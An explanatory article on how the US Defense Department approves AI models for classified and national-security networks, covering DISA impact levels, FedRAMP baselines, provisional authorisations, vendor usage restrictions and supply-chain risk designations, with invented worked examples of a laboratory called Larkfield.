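# Government approval tiers and vendor lists for AI on classified and national-security networks

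## What must be approved before an AI model can run on a military network

The United States military gets its most capable AI models from private companies and reaches most of them through cloud services. Before anyone can use one of these models on a military network, officials must decide whether the service is secure enough for the information it will handle, agree on a contract that includes any limits the supplier places on military use, and decide whether to bar the supplier as a danger to national security. Different people make these decisions under different rules, and a favourable decision on one does not carry over to the others.

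The department's legal name is the Department of Defense. In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order restoring "Department of War" as a secondary title, which officials may use in correspondence, public statements and non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would make that name official, as AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026) reported. In late October the department's spokesman was still urging Congress to write the name into law, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*. Most people call the department the Pentagon, after its headquarters.

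### What the military protects, and on which networks

The security rules start with how information is classified. Under Executive Order 13526, officials classify information by the harm they would expect from its disclosure. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage to national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe that damage.

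Much sensitive material, such as medical records and export-controlled engineering drawings, falls below Confidential. The government calls it controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* explains that this is unclassified information that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The rules also apply to outside organisations that handle CUI for an agency, including AI companies that process it for the military.

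The term "national security system" describes a computer system and the work it does, whatever the markings on its files. The statutory definition, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces, covers systems used for intelligence, for codes and code-breaking related to national security, or for the command and control of forces. It also covers equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, systems critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, and any system that holds classified information. The mission category excludes routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems. A system that holds nothing classified can therefore still be a national security system and face stricter rules. The definition could cover an AI tool that helps a headquarters direct troops but not the same tool used in the payroll office.

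Each kind of information has its own network. The *DISN Connection Process Guide*, from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared communications, lists three separate data services. NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified traffic and connects its users to the public internet. SIPRNet carries Secret traffic, and *Network Services (NS)*, an archived DISA fact sheet, described it as the department's largest interoperable network for command and control. The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret material and "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence that only people with a specific further clearance may see. It was designed for intelligence staff, but by 2019 many users had made it their everyday system to avoid switching back and forth with SIPRNet, a Defense Intelligence Agency official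 said in the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*.

These networks are deliberately separate. Data moves between them only through tightly controlled transfer points, and a model on NIPRNet is not available on SIPRNet until someone installs another copy there. "The military uses this model" can therefore mean several different things, depending on which networks have it.

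### How a cloud service hosts an AI model

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard account of cloud services, describes pooled computing resources that a customer can use on demand over a network. It sorts the services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing, storage and networking and installs its own operating systems and programs. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer adds its own applications. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application and controls little beyond some settings.

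The Pentagon divides security work according to the same three forms. In DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the "mission owner" is the programme manager who uses a cloud service for a defence task. Under infrastructure as a service, the provider secures the buildings, physical networks, servers and storage, and the mission owner secures nearly everything above them. Under software as a service, the provider secures everything up to and including the application, but the mission owner remains responsible for its own data, who may log in, and any settings it can change. If the machines sit in a facility under the military's direct control, the mission owner's responsibility extends to the hardware.

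An AI model fits easily enough into this scheme, since it is physically a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. To serve the model, a host loads a copy of the weights onto machines with specialised chips. A user's question, the prompt, travels over the network to those machines, which compute a reply and send it back. Computing the reply does not alter the weights, so the model learns from a prompt only if somebody keeps the prompt and later trains the model on it.

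| Cloud form | What the military rents | Where the weights sit | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Machines and storage | On rented machines, in a copy that the military or its contractor installs | The team that installed it |
| Platform | A connection to a hosted model, on which a team builds its own application | On the host's machines | The host, though customers can often stay on one version for a time |
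| Software | A finished application, such as a chat assistant | On the provider's machines | The provider |

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, so companies with proprietary models seldom give customers a copy. They prefer the platform or software form, often hosted by a large cloud company. The infrastructure form suits open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. A single chat tool may therefore depend on two suppliers, the laboratory that trained the model and the company that owns the data centre.

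On the public internet, a provider can replace a model or cut off a customer overnight. On an isolated classified network, the provider may have no connection to the running copy. It then cannot see prompts or change the model remotely, and a new version arrives only when someone carries it in and the operators install it. The provider's remaining influence comes from its contract and its power to withhold the next version. Some classified arrangements give a provider's cleared staff more access, so each set-up has to be checked.

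Prompts contain whatever users paste into them, which can include CUI. DISA tells mission owners to make sure that outside cloud developers do not move CUI from the department's network to their own corporate networks. An AI company that copied prompts containing CUI back to its offices to investigate a fault would conflict with that rule. DISA also wants stored data encrypted with keys that only the mission owner controls, so that the provider's staff cannot easily read it and the military can make it permanently unreadable by destroying the keys, without the provider's help. This encryption does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it, because the machine has to work on the prompt in readable form. During processing, protection depends on the safeguards around the machine and the people who administer it. If a service cannot give the mission owner control of the keys for stored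 data, DISA requires the mission owner to analyse the risk with the data's owners before moving any data in, and a named official has to accept the remaining risk.

### The security authorisation

Security approval has two layers. First, DISA grants a cloud service a provisional authorisation, a Pentagon-wide finding that the service meets the department's requirements at a stated impact level (the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive a service's data may be). Any mission owner can rely on that finding, but must still obtain an authority to operate for its own system. The mission owner's authorising official grants this authority, formally accepting the remaining risk and allowing the system to run.

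In the second layer, the authorising official must weigh both the safeguards and the remaining weaknesses that a system inherits from its cloud provider. DISA says its assessment for a provisional authorisation does not currently test every control that a mission owner might write into a contract, so the mission owner must check and monitor the untested ones itself. The mission owner must also register the service's connections and arrange for a cybersecurity team to monitor the service. DISA's cloud guide covers systems only up to Secret, and systems above that level follow other department policies.

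These requirements concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems, so a service can meet all of them and still host a model that gives wrong answers. An authorising official accepts the risk of a system as it stands on the day of approval. If the provider later swaps in a new model, a large part of what the official reviewed has changed, even if every firewall is the same.

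DISA also publishes configuration guides for individual products, but it warns that the existence of a guide does not mean the product is approved for purchase or use.

### The contract and its terms

Permission to buy comes separately, from the Pentagon's chief information officer, who sets its computing policy. The military services and defence agencies may buy cloud services directly from companies or through DISA or another federal agency. Each service or agency remains responsible for deciding which data and missions it puts on an outside provider's machines. DISA's guide calls for a written business case for each use, which must consider DISA's own cloud services as an alternative. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which the department set up in 2022 to spread data and AI tools across the services, can also buy AI and negotiate with a laboratory on behalf of all of them.

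The contract's security terms must state which party secures what, who owns the data, which country's law applies, and how the parties will clean up if classified material ends up on a system not approved for it. For data above the public level, the contract must also limit which nationalities may have access on the provider's side.

AI suppliers introduced another kind of term, the usage restriction, which forbids certain uses of their models. Server makers rarely try to control what their customers compute, but AI laboratories publish lists of prohibited uses, some of them military. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the Pentagon signed agreements in May 2026 to put several companies' AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". On its face, that phrase makes the law the limit, with no separate list from the supplier. The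 debate over such wording does not concern whether the service is secure. Supporters hold that elected governments, not vendors, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. Those who want restrictions reply that the law was written before these systems existed and permits uses that the makers think their models cannot yet perform safely.

### Exclusion of a supplier

Several laws also let the government exclude a company altogether when officials find that the company endangers national security systems, a finding known as a supply-chain risk designation. The laws give this power to the head of the department, so at the Pentagon the Secretary or a senior official with delegated authority decides. DISA's assessors and lower-level authorising officials cannot overrule the decision.

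A provisional authorisation applies to a service and a contract to a deal, but a designation excluding a vendor applies to the company and can extend to its products in other firms' systems. A cloud host with a clean security record may therefore have to remove a model from its catalogue because of who made it.

An invented case shows how one of these decisions can allow a use that another blocks. A company named Larkfield trains a language model, and a cloud firm hosts it on a service that DISA has authorised for CUI. An Army depot wants the model to draft maintenance reports. Its authorising official grants the authority to operate, and the depot signs a contract in which Larkfield forbids the use of its model to choose targets. The depot doesn't need the model for that, and the tool goes into service. Then a planning staff asks for the same model to help select targets. The security paperwork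 is sound, but Larkfield will not change its terms, so the staff cannot have the model. Another office accepts the terms but wants to work with Secret files, which the hosting service is not authorised to handle. A year later a foreign investor buys Larkfield, and the Secretary designates it a supply-chain risk. The depot has to stop using the model, even though DISA has found no new flaw in the hosting service and the depot is happy with its reports.

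Something close to that last step happened in 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The dispute was over Anthropic's safety restrictions on military use, and no foreign buyer was involved. Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks when the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By May, Martin wrote, the Pentagon was bringing in other companies' models to replace Claude.

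## How the impact levels came about and what each one covers, 2011 to 2024

The Pentagon built its impact levels on FedRAMP, a civilian programme. In December 2011 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, told departments to use cloud services that had passed FedRAMP's security assessment and to share their own approvals with other agencies. An accredited outside firm tests a service and other agencies reuse the results, a principle that DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017) calls "do once, use many times". FedRAMP's baselines do not cover national security systems or classified information, so the military needed its own scale.

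### From six levels to four

Rice (2018), in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (CC SRG)*, a set of DISA briefing slides, starts the history in July 2012. That month the Pentagon's chief information officer made DISA the department's "enterprise cloud service broker", the go-between for military offices that wanted cloud services. To secure those services, DISA developed the Cloud Security Model, which sorted information into six levels. Level 1 was for information approved for public release, level 3 for the less sensitive kinds of CUI, and level 6 for classified information. DISA issued the requirements for levels 1 and 2 in May 2013 and for levels 3 to 5 in March 2014. Rice lists no release for level 6.

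While this scale was in force, the trade publication Defense Daily reported that commercial providers could serve only levels 1 and 2, and that more sensitive data had to stay in milCloud, the department's own cloud.

The broker arrangement lasted less than two and a half years. On 15 December 2014 the chief information officer issued a memo that abolished the broker and let the military services and defence agencies buy cloud services directly, as long as they met FedRAMP's and DISA's requirements. DISA kept control of the security and connection rules. (Rice's slides date the memo to December 2015, but DISA cited it in a January 2015 guide.) This began the separation between buying a service and judging its security that still exists throughout the system.

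Four weeks later the Department of Defense (DoD) published that guide, the first *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, written by DISA. It replaced the Cloud Security Model and cut the six levels to four to make choosing between them simpler. DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 but kept the old numbers to match earlier documents, so the levels have been 2, 4, 5 and 6 ever since.

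The 2015 guide also lowered the standard of protection for levels 5 and 6. The old model had called for controls suited to systems where a breach would do high harm, but the new guide set every level at moderate. DISA reasoned that most systems bound for commercial data centres were only moderately sensitive. FedRAMP also had no "high" set of controls yet for DISA to adopt. An office whose system did need high protection had to put it in a military facility assessed to the stricter standard, or pay a company for the extra security under its contract.

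Before commercial firms reached level 6, ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, quoted Vietmeyer, an associate director in the chief information officer's office, as saying that level 6 for commercial providers was still "in planning phase". At the time, the Pentagon kept its Secret data on milCloud and other internal systems. Vietmeyer added that the department was working with the intelligence agencies, which also wanted a Secret-level cloud.

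### The revisions and the 2024 split

DISA revised the *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* three times, in 2016, 2017 and 2022. Rice calls the 2016 and 2017 releases significant updates. The 2015 definitions of the levels said little about who could use a service at each one. By 2017, DISA was listing which customers could share a cloud at each level and how each group should connect to it.

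These revisions kept the level numbers but changed the protection each level required. In 2018 the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, the standard set of controls for systems of moderate sensitivity, was still the minimum for every provisional authorisation, according to Rice. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a later text of the combined guide under which DISA already assessed level 6 services against FedRAMP High. The provider guide of January 2025 requires the High baseline at both levels 5 and 6. It gave existing services at those levels until the end of 2025 to meet the current edition of the federal control catalogue, and thirty days to submit a plan for moving to High. Two services with level 5 authorisations in 2024 could therefore have been authorised against different baselines.

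In June 2024 DISA split its cloud security guide in two, which Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, described as the most obvious change in the new edition. One guide sets out what providers must do to sell to the military, and the other covers how mission owners should configure and run what they build on a provider's service. The mission owner guide, *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024), is a list of separate rules that an inspector can check one by one. One rule requires the mission owner to give each login to the provider's customer portal no more access than it needs. DISA kept the provider guide as an ordinary document because most of its readers work outside the Defense Department.

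DISA reissued both guides on 30 January 2025, and the definitions below come from those editions.

### What each level admits

DISA defines an impact level by combining the sensitivity of the information with the harm that would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable. The mission owner categorises its system and looks for the level that fits best. Where CUI or mission data is involved, the mission's authorising official decides. A service at a higher level can also hold less sensitive data, though DISA recommends that offices choose according to risk.

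| Level | What it admits | Example | Who may share the cloud | How military users connect | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and some non-public information that is not CUI | A recruiting website | Anyone | Over the internet | MMx |
| 4 | CUI and other mission data | A military police report on a theft | Governments at every level, the companies that support them and sometimes other businesses | From NIPRNet, through an approved gateway | MMx |
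| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | An unclassified system that assigns transport aircraft to missions | The federal government only | From NIPRNet, through an approved gateway | HHx |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | The route and timing of a planned patrol | The federal government only, on dedicated equipment in approved buildings | Through private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits | HHx |

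Level 2 covers all information cleared for public release. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) also allows some non-public unclassified information whose disclosure would have only a "limited adverse effect". An internal schedule of classroom bookings, protected by a user name and password, might qualify. CUI and data from military operations are not allowed. The provider can sell the same service to anyone, so an Army web page may share machines with an online shop. Users connect over the open internet, and the department relies on the defences that the provider gives all its customers. Rice's briefing counts moving public websites to an outside cloud as a security gain, because attackers can no longer use those sites to get into the military's own network.

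Even public information needs protection against tampering, since an intruder could cause harm by posting a false evacuation notice on a base's website.

At level 4, DISA assumes that disclosure would have a "serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or people. The level covers CUI and other mission data, including data that directly supports military operations. The office that owns the information is responsible for designating it as CUI. Some kinds of CUI, such as personal data, may need an assessment beyond the provisional authorisation before they can go onto a level 4 service.

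State, local and tribal governments can use the same level 4 cloud as the Pentagon, and so can companies working for any of them. DISA sometimes admits other businesses too. These customers may share physical machines if the provider can show strong "virtual separation", meaning software barriers such as encryption and access controls. The barriers must stop customers from reaching each other's files and let the provider give investigators one customer's data without exposing the military's.

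Military users on NIPRNet reach a level 4 service over private links, through a gateway that the department provides and the chief information officer has approved. This extends the military's network boundary to the provider, so the department's cybersecurity teams can watch the traffic. Customers outside the department set up their own connections, which may run over the internet.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is harder to define because DISA uses the same phrase, "serious adverse effect", for both. Information goes to level 5 when its owner judges that level 4 gives too little protection, or when a law or regulation calls for more. Unclassified national security systems must also be at level 5 or higher, even if none of their files looks especially sensitive.

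The level also determines who else may use the cloud. At the time of Rice's 2018 briefing, level 5 required only nine more controls than level 4, but a level 5 service could serve only the Pentagon and other federal agencies. That restriction remains. Federal customers may share equipment with one another behind virtual barriers, but the provider must physically separate them from everyone else, including state and local governments. A company whose level 4 service also serves a state police force must therefore set up separate equipment before it can offer level 5. DISA says it is reviewing this rule with the National Security Agency, so the rule may change.

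Level 6 is the only level for classified information, and it covers information only up to Secret. Since the 2015 guide, DISA has qualified this limit with the words "at this time". The whole service must run on equipment dedicated to federal customers, in buildings approved for classified work. DISA treats it as a closed environment, which must also contain the systems the provider uses to manage the service. The separation rules for the lower levels cover servers, storage and networks, while the level 6 rules also cover the rooms that house them.

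A company can offer level 6 services only if it has a contract with the Pentagon or another federal department. For that reason, DISA does not count these services as commercially available, although it expects each to be an exact or close copy of what the company sells to the public.

### The rating letters, and why FedRAMP's scale is different

Codes such as MMx and HHx give separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order. The letters come from a federal standard, FIPS 199, which rates the possible harm from a breach as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). MMx therefore calls for moderate protection against both disclosure and tampering. The x means the level sets no rating of its own for availability.

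DISA leaves availability requirements to the customer because needs differ so much between missions. A payroll office, for example, can wait longer for a server to come back than an operations centre can. Each mission owner has to check what availability a provider offers and write any further requirements into the contract. The 2017 guide suggests a clause that limits maintenance outages to four hours a month.

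The ratings have changed more than the level numbers. After DISA set everything to moderate in 2015, the 2017 guide rated level 2 L-M-x, which suited public websites because they hold little confidential information but need protection from tampering. The 2025 guide puts levels 2 and 4 at MMx and raises levels 5 and 6 to HHx, but DISA still describes the harm at levels 5 and 6 as "serious", which is the FIPS 199 word for moderate. The word is even more confusing at level 6, because the classification rules also define Secret by "serious damage", meaning damage to national security as a whole.

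FedRAMP also uses the term "impact level" for its low, moderate and high sets of security controls, and people often confuse these with the Pentagon's numbered levels. FedRAMP grades a service only by the harm a breach could do, while the Pentagon's levels also take account of the type of information, the other customers on the cloud and the network through which users connect. DISA says it is inaccurate to call a Pentagon authorisation a FedRAMP impact level.

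The two scales only partly match. A service with FedRAMP Moderate or High approval can host level 2 data without a separate written authorisation from DISA, but FedRAMP Low is not enough for any level. For level 4, DISA starts from either Moderate or High and assesses further defence requirements. For levels 5 and 6, it starts from High and adds the controls for national security systems, plus another set for classified information. A service advertised as "FedRAMP High" can therefore host the Pentagon's public information and already meets some of the requirements for the higher levels, but DISA has not necessarily authorised it for CUI.

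### Above Secret, and the label "Impact Level 7"

Both of DISA's 2025 guides stop at Secret and contain no level 7, but the term has entered official use. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reported that the agreements of May 2026 covered "Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 network environments". Since level 6 covers Secret, level 7 would naturally mean Top Secret. Oracle, one of the eight companies, described its own services in a way that fits the published scale better, listing DISA's levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and, separately, "Top Secret and Special Access Programs environments". A special access programme restricts a secret to named people, beyond the usual rules for its classification.

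Top Secret approvals are handled separately. DISA notes in its provider guide that the intelligence agencies offer approved cloud services above Secret, and gives an email address at the chief information officer's cloud team for more information. It doesn't provide a procedure, list of controls or catalogue of services. The 2015 guide had already left Top Secret and compartmented information to "other policies", and the 2017 guide identified these as policies of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

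The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, publishes baselines that set out which controls from the federal catalogue a military system needs. It is responsible for security standards for classified systems generally, including those above Secret. The intelligence agencies also have their own authorisation rules. In 2008 the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 503, which had each agency name officials to accept the risk of its systems and asked agencies to honour one another's assessments. This resembles the Pentagon's two-layer method, but without DISA's provisional authorisation as the common starting point.

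Readers cannot learn from DISA's public guides which official approved a particular Top Secret AI service, against which controls, or what the approval covers. The coverage matters a great deal above Secret because much Top Secret material is compartmented, so a model that one group of analysts may use could be off limits to colleagues on the same network. When a company or the Pentagon announces that a model is available at "IL7", the label indicates roughly how sensitive the network is but, unlike "IL5", does not refer to a published standard that an outsider could check.

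## What a provider must do to be authorised

The Pentagon normally assesses outside computing services without formally authorising them, but its chief information officer decided that cloud services needed both a provisional authorisation from DISA and an authority to operate from an official at the customer's organisation. DISA's January 2025 provider guide describes the process, but the Pentagon began changing parts of it later that year.

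### From sponsor to signature

A company cannot apply for level 4, 5 or 6 by itself. A military service or defence agency that wants its product has to sponsor the company and file the request through a Pentagon website. HPCMP, the Pentagon's supercomputing programme, tells potential sponsors that a dedicated cloud team will help them through pre-screening, assessment and validation.

*DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025), a set of briefing slides, lists the steps in order. After the sponsor files its request, DISA holds an intake meeting, reviews the paperwork and brings in a joint validation team, which approves the assessment plan. An outside assessor then tests the service and, with the provider, delivers the results. The validation team checks them, a security working group comments, and DISA's authorising official decides whether to authorise the service.

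The amount of work depends on which FedRAMP approval the provider already holds. DISA prefers providers that have, or are seeking, approval from FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board, because Pentagon officials took part in that board's reviews and so already knew the evidence. A provider with approval from a civilian agency can also apply if an accredited outside assessor did the testing. DISA tells its assessors to read these approvals carefully, since the civilian agency may have accepted risks that the military should not. A commercial provider with neither approval can be authorised only if a defence organisation has a validated need that no other service can meet. That organisation must then find the resources for a full assessment.

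The outside assessor is usually a private firm that the provider hires. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation accredits these firms, and FedRAMP's managers give final approval. One firm tests the FedRAMP and defence requirements together, at the highest level the provider hopes to reach, and a service that passes receives the lower levels automatically. The Pentagon's team then works from the provider's security plan, the assessor's report, and a list of remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Since the provider chooses its own assessor, the rigour of the process depends heavily on how closely the Pentagon's team questions the report.

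DISA's assessors use the evidence to judge the overall risk, and DISA's authorising official signs the provisional authorisation on behalf of the chief information officer. The official also considers matters outside the numbered controls, such as where the data centres are and who runs the systems that manage the service. DISA then lists the service in a catalogue for military customers. If a Navy official signs an authorisation instead, only the Navy can use the service.

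The available estimate of how long an assessment takes is DISA's, reported by ExecutiveGov, which was usually three months. That excludes the time a company spends preparing. ExecutiveGov also quoted Gordon Bass, then a DISA branch chief, as saying that level 4 required about 10 percent more controls than FedRAMP's 325. Both figures date from before DISA adopted the current control catalogue and the High baseline for level 5.

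A company bidding for off-site cloud work must hold a provisional authorisation at the right level, or show that it can get one before the contract is awarded, unless the chief information officer waives this rule. A company that will build a private version of its cloud service inside a government facility may sign the contract first, but it needs the authorisation before anyone uses the service.

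The customer's authorising official then reads DISA's assessment documents. If an inherited weakness looks unacceptable, the customer can add its own safeguard or have the provider add one under the contract. A customer buying finished software, such as a chat assistant, inherits most of its security controls from the provider.

DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) lists controls that customers may want to write into the contract, nine at level 4 and thirteen at levels 5 and 6. One, AC-2(13), concerns disabling the accounts of people who pose a high risk. DISA's connection office must also approve the link to the military's network.

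If the department's chief information officer and DISA designate a commercial service as an enterprise service, it can receive a department-wide authority to operate. Any military service or agency may adopt that authority, which spares its offices some of this work.

### What an authorisation covers

A provisional authorisation covers one service, so a company whose storage service is authorised at level 5 must still put its chat assistant through the process. So must a company that builds software on another company's authorised cloud. The software inherits the cloud's protections and weaknesses, but DISA still assesses it because it has to meet many of the same controls as the servers it runs on.

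Company A is also responsible to the Pentagon for B's compliance, and must disclose every outside cloud service it relies on. If B's service has no authorisation, DISA examines it as part of A's application, but B does not gain its own authorisation. DISA therefore recommends building only on authorised services.

Many applications send data to other companies for small jobs such as notifications or security scanning. At levels 4 and 5, the provider must keep sensitive defence data away from any such service unless that service has its own authorisation or the application's authorisation covers it.

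DISA does not authorise data centres separately. For unclassified services, the outside assessor checks the building as part of the service. If a company installs a copy of its authorised service on a military base, the authorisation does not carry over, because the equipment and the building are different. Assessors can use the earlier findings, but the copy needs an authority to operate before it goes into production.

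### The requirements at each level

DISA adds extra controls to the civilian baseline and sets stricter values for some controls that FedRAMP already requires. It calls these additions "FedRAMP+". Many come from CNSSI 1253, the Committee on National Security Systems' instruction on baselines. CNSSI 1253 also contains "overlays", which are sets of controls for particular kinds of information, such as personal or classified data.

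| Level | FedRAMP baseline | Defence additions | Provider staff who may have access | Minimum background investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moderate | None | Anyone | Tier 1 |
| 4 | Moderate | CNSSI 1253 controls at MMx, and overlays that suit the data | US citizens, US nationals and "US persons" | Tier 2 |
| 5 | High | CNSSI 1253 controls at HHx, overlays, and more controls for national security systems | US citizens, US nationals and "US persons" | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for staff with access to customer data |
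| 6 | High | Everything required for level 5 national security systems, and the Classified Information Overlay | US citizens only | Tier 3, or Tier 5 where the effects could be government-wide or worldwide |

DISA adjusts the settings of controls such as AC-7, which covers failed logins. A provider must lock an administrator's account after three wrong attempts, or five if the person uses a SIPRNet token, and only another administrator can unlock it.

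**Staff.** The citizenship rules apply to anyone who can access the systems or the information on them. "US persons" is a term from export law that includes permanent residents. Providers do not normally let their staff read customers' data, but DISA points out that administrators could gain access to it through their duties.

The investigation tiers run from Tier 1, for low-risk posts, to Tier 5, for the most sensitive. DISA's summary table also lists Tier 3 for some level 5 posts that involve national security, but this is missing from the accompanying text. At level 5, a provider can use a less thoroughly investigated administrator for sensitive work if that person gets access only when needed and a supervisor with a Tier 4 investigation oversees the work. At level 6, the supervisor needs a Tier 5 investigation and the administrator needs a Tier 3. Cleaners and repair workers who enter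 the server rooms need an investigation or an escort.

Under control SA-9(5), defence data must stay under exclusive US legal jurisdiction so that foreign governments cannot seize it. The provider must keep the data in the fifty states, the District of Columbia or outlying US areas, unless it is on military premises. An authorising official can make an exception, and the contracting officer must then tell the provider in writing. The provider must also give the government a list of every place where the data could be.

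DISA worries that an attacker might break through the software separating customers on shared machines, or that police might seize another customer's files from a disk that also holds military data. The provider guide is inconsistent about level 5. One passage allows software separation between military and outside customers at levels 2, 4 and 5, but the rules specific to level 5 require physical separation. A provider that follows the stricter rule satisfies both.

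**Use of the data.** The Pentagon owns whatever its users put into a service, and the provider may use it only as the contract allows. DISA forbids providers to "data mine" email, files, databases or communications for other purposes. Under these terms, an AI laboratory could train a model on military prompts only if its contract permitted it. The provider owns its logs of usage, billing and system health unless the contract says otherwise.

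The service must let customers hold the encryption keys for their stored data. Customers can keep the keys on equipment inside the military's own network, rent a dedicated device that only they manage, or use a provider's key service that the National Security Agency has evaluated. The agency's evaluation takes at least three months. Cryptographic software must also pass validation under the federal standard FIPS 140.

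For finished software, the rule on customer-held keys covers data that the provider keeps, but not data that the service processes in real time and then discards. A chat assistant would therefore need a customer key if it saves users' conversations, but not if it discards each prompt after answering it.

**Network access.** A boundary cloud access point connects NIPRNet to a commercial cloud at levels 4 and 5. Its firewalls and monitoring equipment protect the military's network from the provider. It lets through replies to military users but blocks traffic that starts on the provider's side, with specific exceptions. The provider or the customer remains responsible for protecting the application in the cloud.

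The provider must offer a private connection that avoids the internet. It can be authorised before it installs the equipment, but it must be willing to install it, and it negotiates the cost with the customer. Most commercial clouds also serve the public, so the provider must prove that an intruder could not enter its cloud from the internet and cross into NIPRNet.

A level 5 service must keep working for NIPRNet users if the Pentagon cuts its own connection to the internet. DISA also considers this when it reviews level 4 services, but it tells customers who need a guarantee at that level to put it in the contract.

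**Supply chain.** At levels 4, 5 and 6 the provider submits a plan for keeping counterfeit, unreliable or malicious parts and software out of its service. DISA assesses the plan against the "SR" family of controls in the federal catalogue. The plan covers what the provider buys. Separate laws allow the government to bar the provider itself.

### Keeping the authorisation

After the signature, the provider must keep supplying evidence for as long as the military uses the service. It scans for vulnerabilities every month, and an approved assessor examines the service every year. FedRAMP's process covers the civilian controls, DISA follows up on the added defence requirements, and the customer checks compliance with any extra terms in its contract.

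The provider has 30 days to deal with a high or critical weakness and 90 days for a moderate one. To leave a weakness in place or lower its severity rating, the provider needs approval from the Pentagon's cloud authorising official. Missed deadlines can lead to a formal review and then a corrective action plan.

A provider must give the Pentagon 30 days' notice of any significant change, meaning one likely to affect the system's security. After the change, an outside assessor tests the service again. DISA can revoke the authorisation if a provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk. It is not obvious when a new AI model would count as a significant change. Putting new weights on the same servers may not change the boundary of the authorised service. An update that lets the model run code or contact other systems could more easily affect security.

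Once a provider's security team has made a first check and decided that an incident is reportable, the provider has one hour to send an initial report, even if it is incomplete. Providers at levels 2 to 5 use an online form, and those at level 6 use SIPRNet email or a secure phone or fax. The provider must also preserve evidence, such as copies of affected machines and their logs, in a form that would hold up in a prosecution. DISA must approve the provider's incident response plan before granting the authorisation.

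A change of ownership requires six months' notice to DISA, the chief information officer and the customers. DISA's authorising official then reviews whether the authorisation should continue, and customers have time to move their data out. The rule also applies when the company being sold provides the cloud that hosts another company's application.

DISA can revoke an authorisation if the service loses its FedRAMP approval or the provider stops meeting its security duties. An application may also lose its authorisation if the cloud it runs on loses its own. A provider that cannot or will not fix the cause may be in breach of contract. DISA calls revocation an extreme measure and says it will work with the provider to avoid it.

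Level 2 services rely on their FedRAMP approval alone. DISA (2019) said in an August notice that if FedRAMP suspended, revoked or limited a service's authorisation, the Pentagon would stop accepting the service at level 2 until the provider had resolved the problems.

### An example: a chat model at level 5, then level 6

Suppose Larkfield, the invented laboratory whose model an Army depot used for maintenance reports, decides to sell the military its own chat assistant. It runs the assistant on servers rented from Halden, a cloud company whose infrastructure service has a level 5 authorisation.

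Larkfield first has to check what Halden's authorisation covers. If Halden added its AI-chip servers after it was authorised and never had them assessed, DISA will examine them as part of Larkfield's application. Larkfield also needs a sponsor, so a planning staff that wants the assistant persuades its command to file the request. An outside assessor then tests the assistant against the FedRAMP High baseline and the additional defence requirements.

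| Matter | What Larkfield inherits from Halden at level 5 | What Larkfield must prove at level 5 | What changes at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | US data centres, guards, and equipment that only federal customers share | That it keeps no defence data elsewhere | The whole service runs on dedicated equipment in buildings approved for Secret work |
| Staff | Checks on Halden's employees | Checks on its own engineers who can reach the systems | Only US citizens, with clearances |
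| Logins | Controls on Halden's own administrators | Military ID cards for users and hardware tokens for its administrators | SIPRNet tokens for users and administrators |
| Saved conversations | Halden's encryption devices | That the customer controls the keys and can erase individual records | Keys and stored data stay inside the Secret environment |
| Network | Halden's private link to NIPRNet | That the assistant opens no route from the internet | The service joins SIPRNet as a closed Secret enclave |

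Larkfield's public assistant may need changes before it can be authorised. If it sends prompts to another company to check for abuse, Larkfield must move the check inside the authorised service, use a company whose service is authorised, or drop the check. The assistant must also work without web search, in case the Pentagon disconnects from the internet.

Once DISA has signed, the planning staff's own official decides whether to use the assistant. The official reads in the assessment that Larkfield has been slow to remove departed employees' accounts, and asks for a contract term requiring same-day removal. Larkfield agrees, and the official grants the authority to operate.

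A few months later, an officer pastes a Secret paragraph into the assistant, which is authorised only for unclassified information. This is called a "data spill". If Larkfield has encrypted each saved conversation with its own key, the planning staff can destroy the key to that conversation and leave the rest readable. If all the conversations shared one key, destroying it would make them all unreadable. The staff must also deal with backups and any unencrypted copy left in the memory of a running machine.

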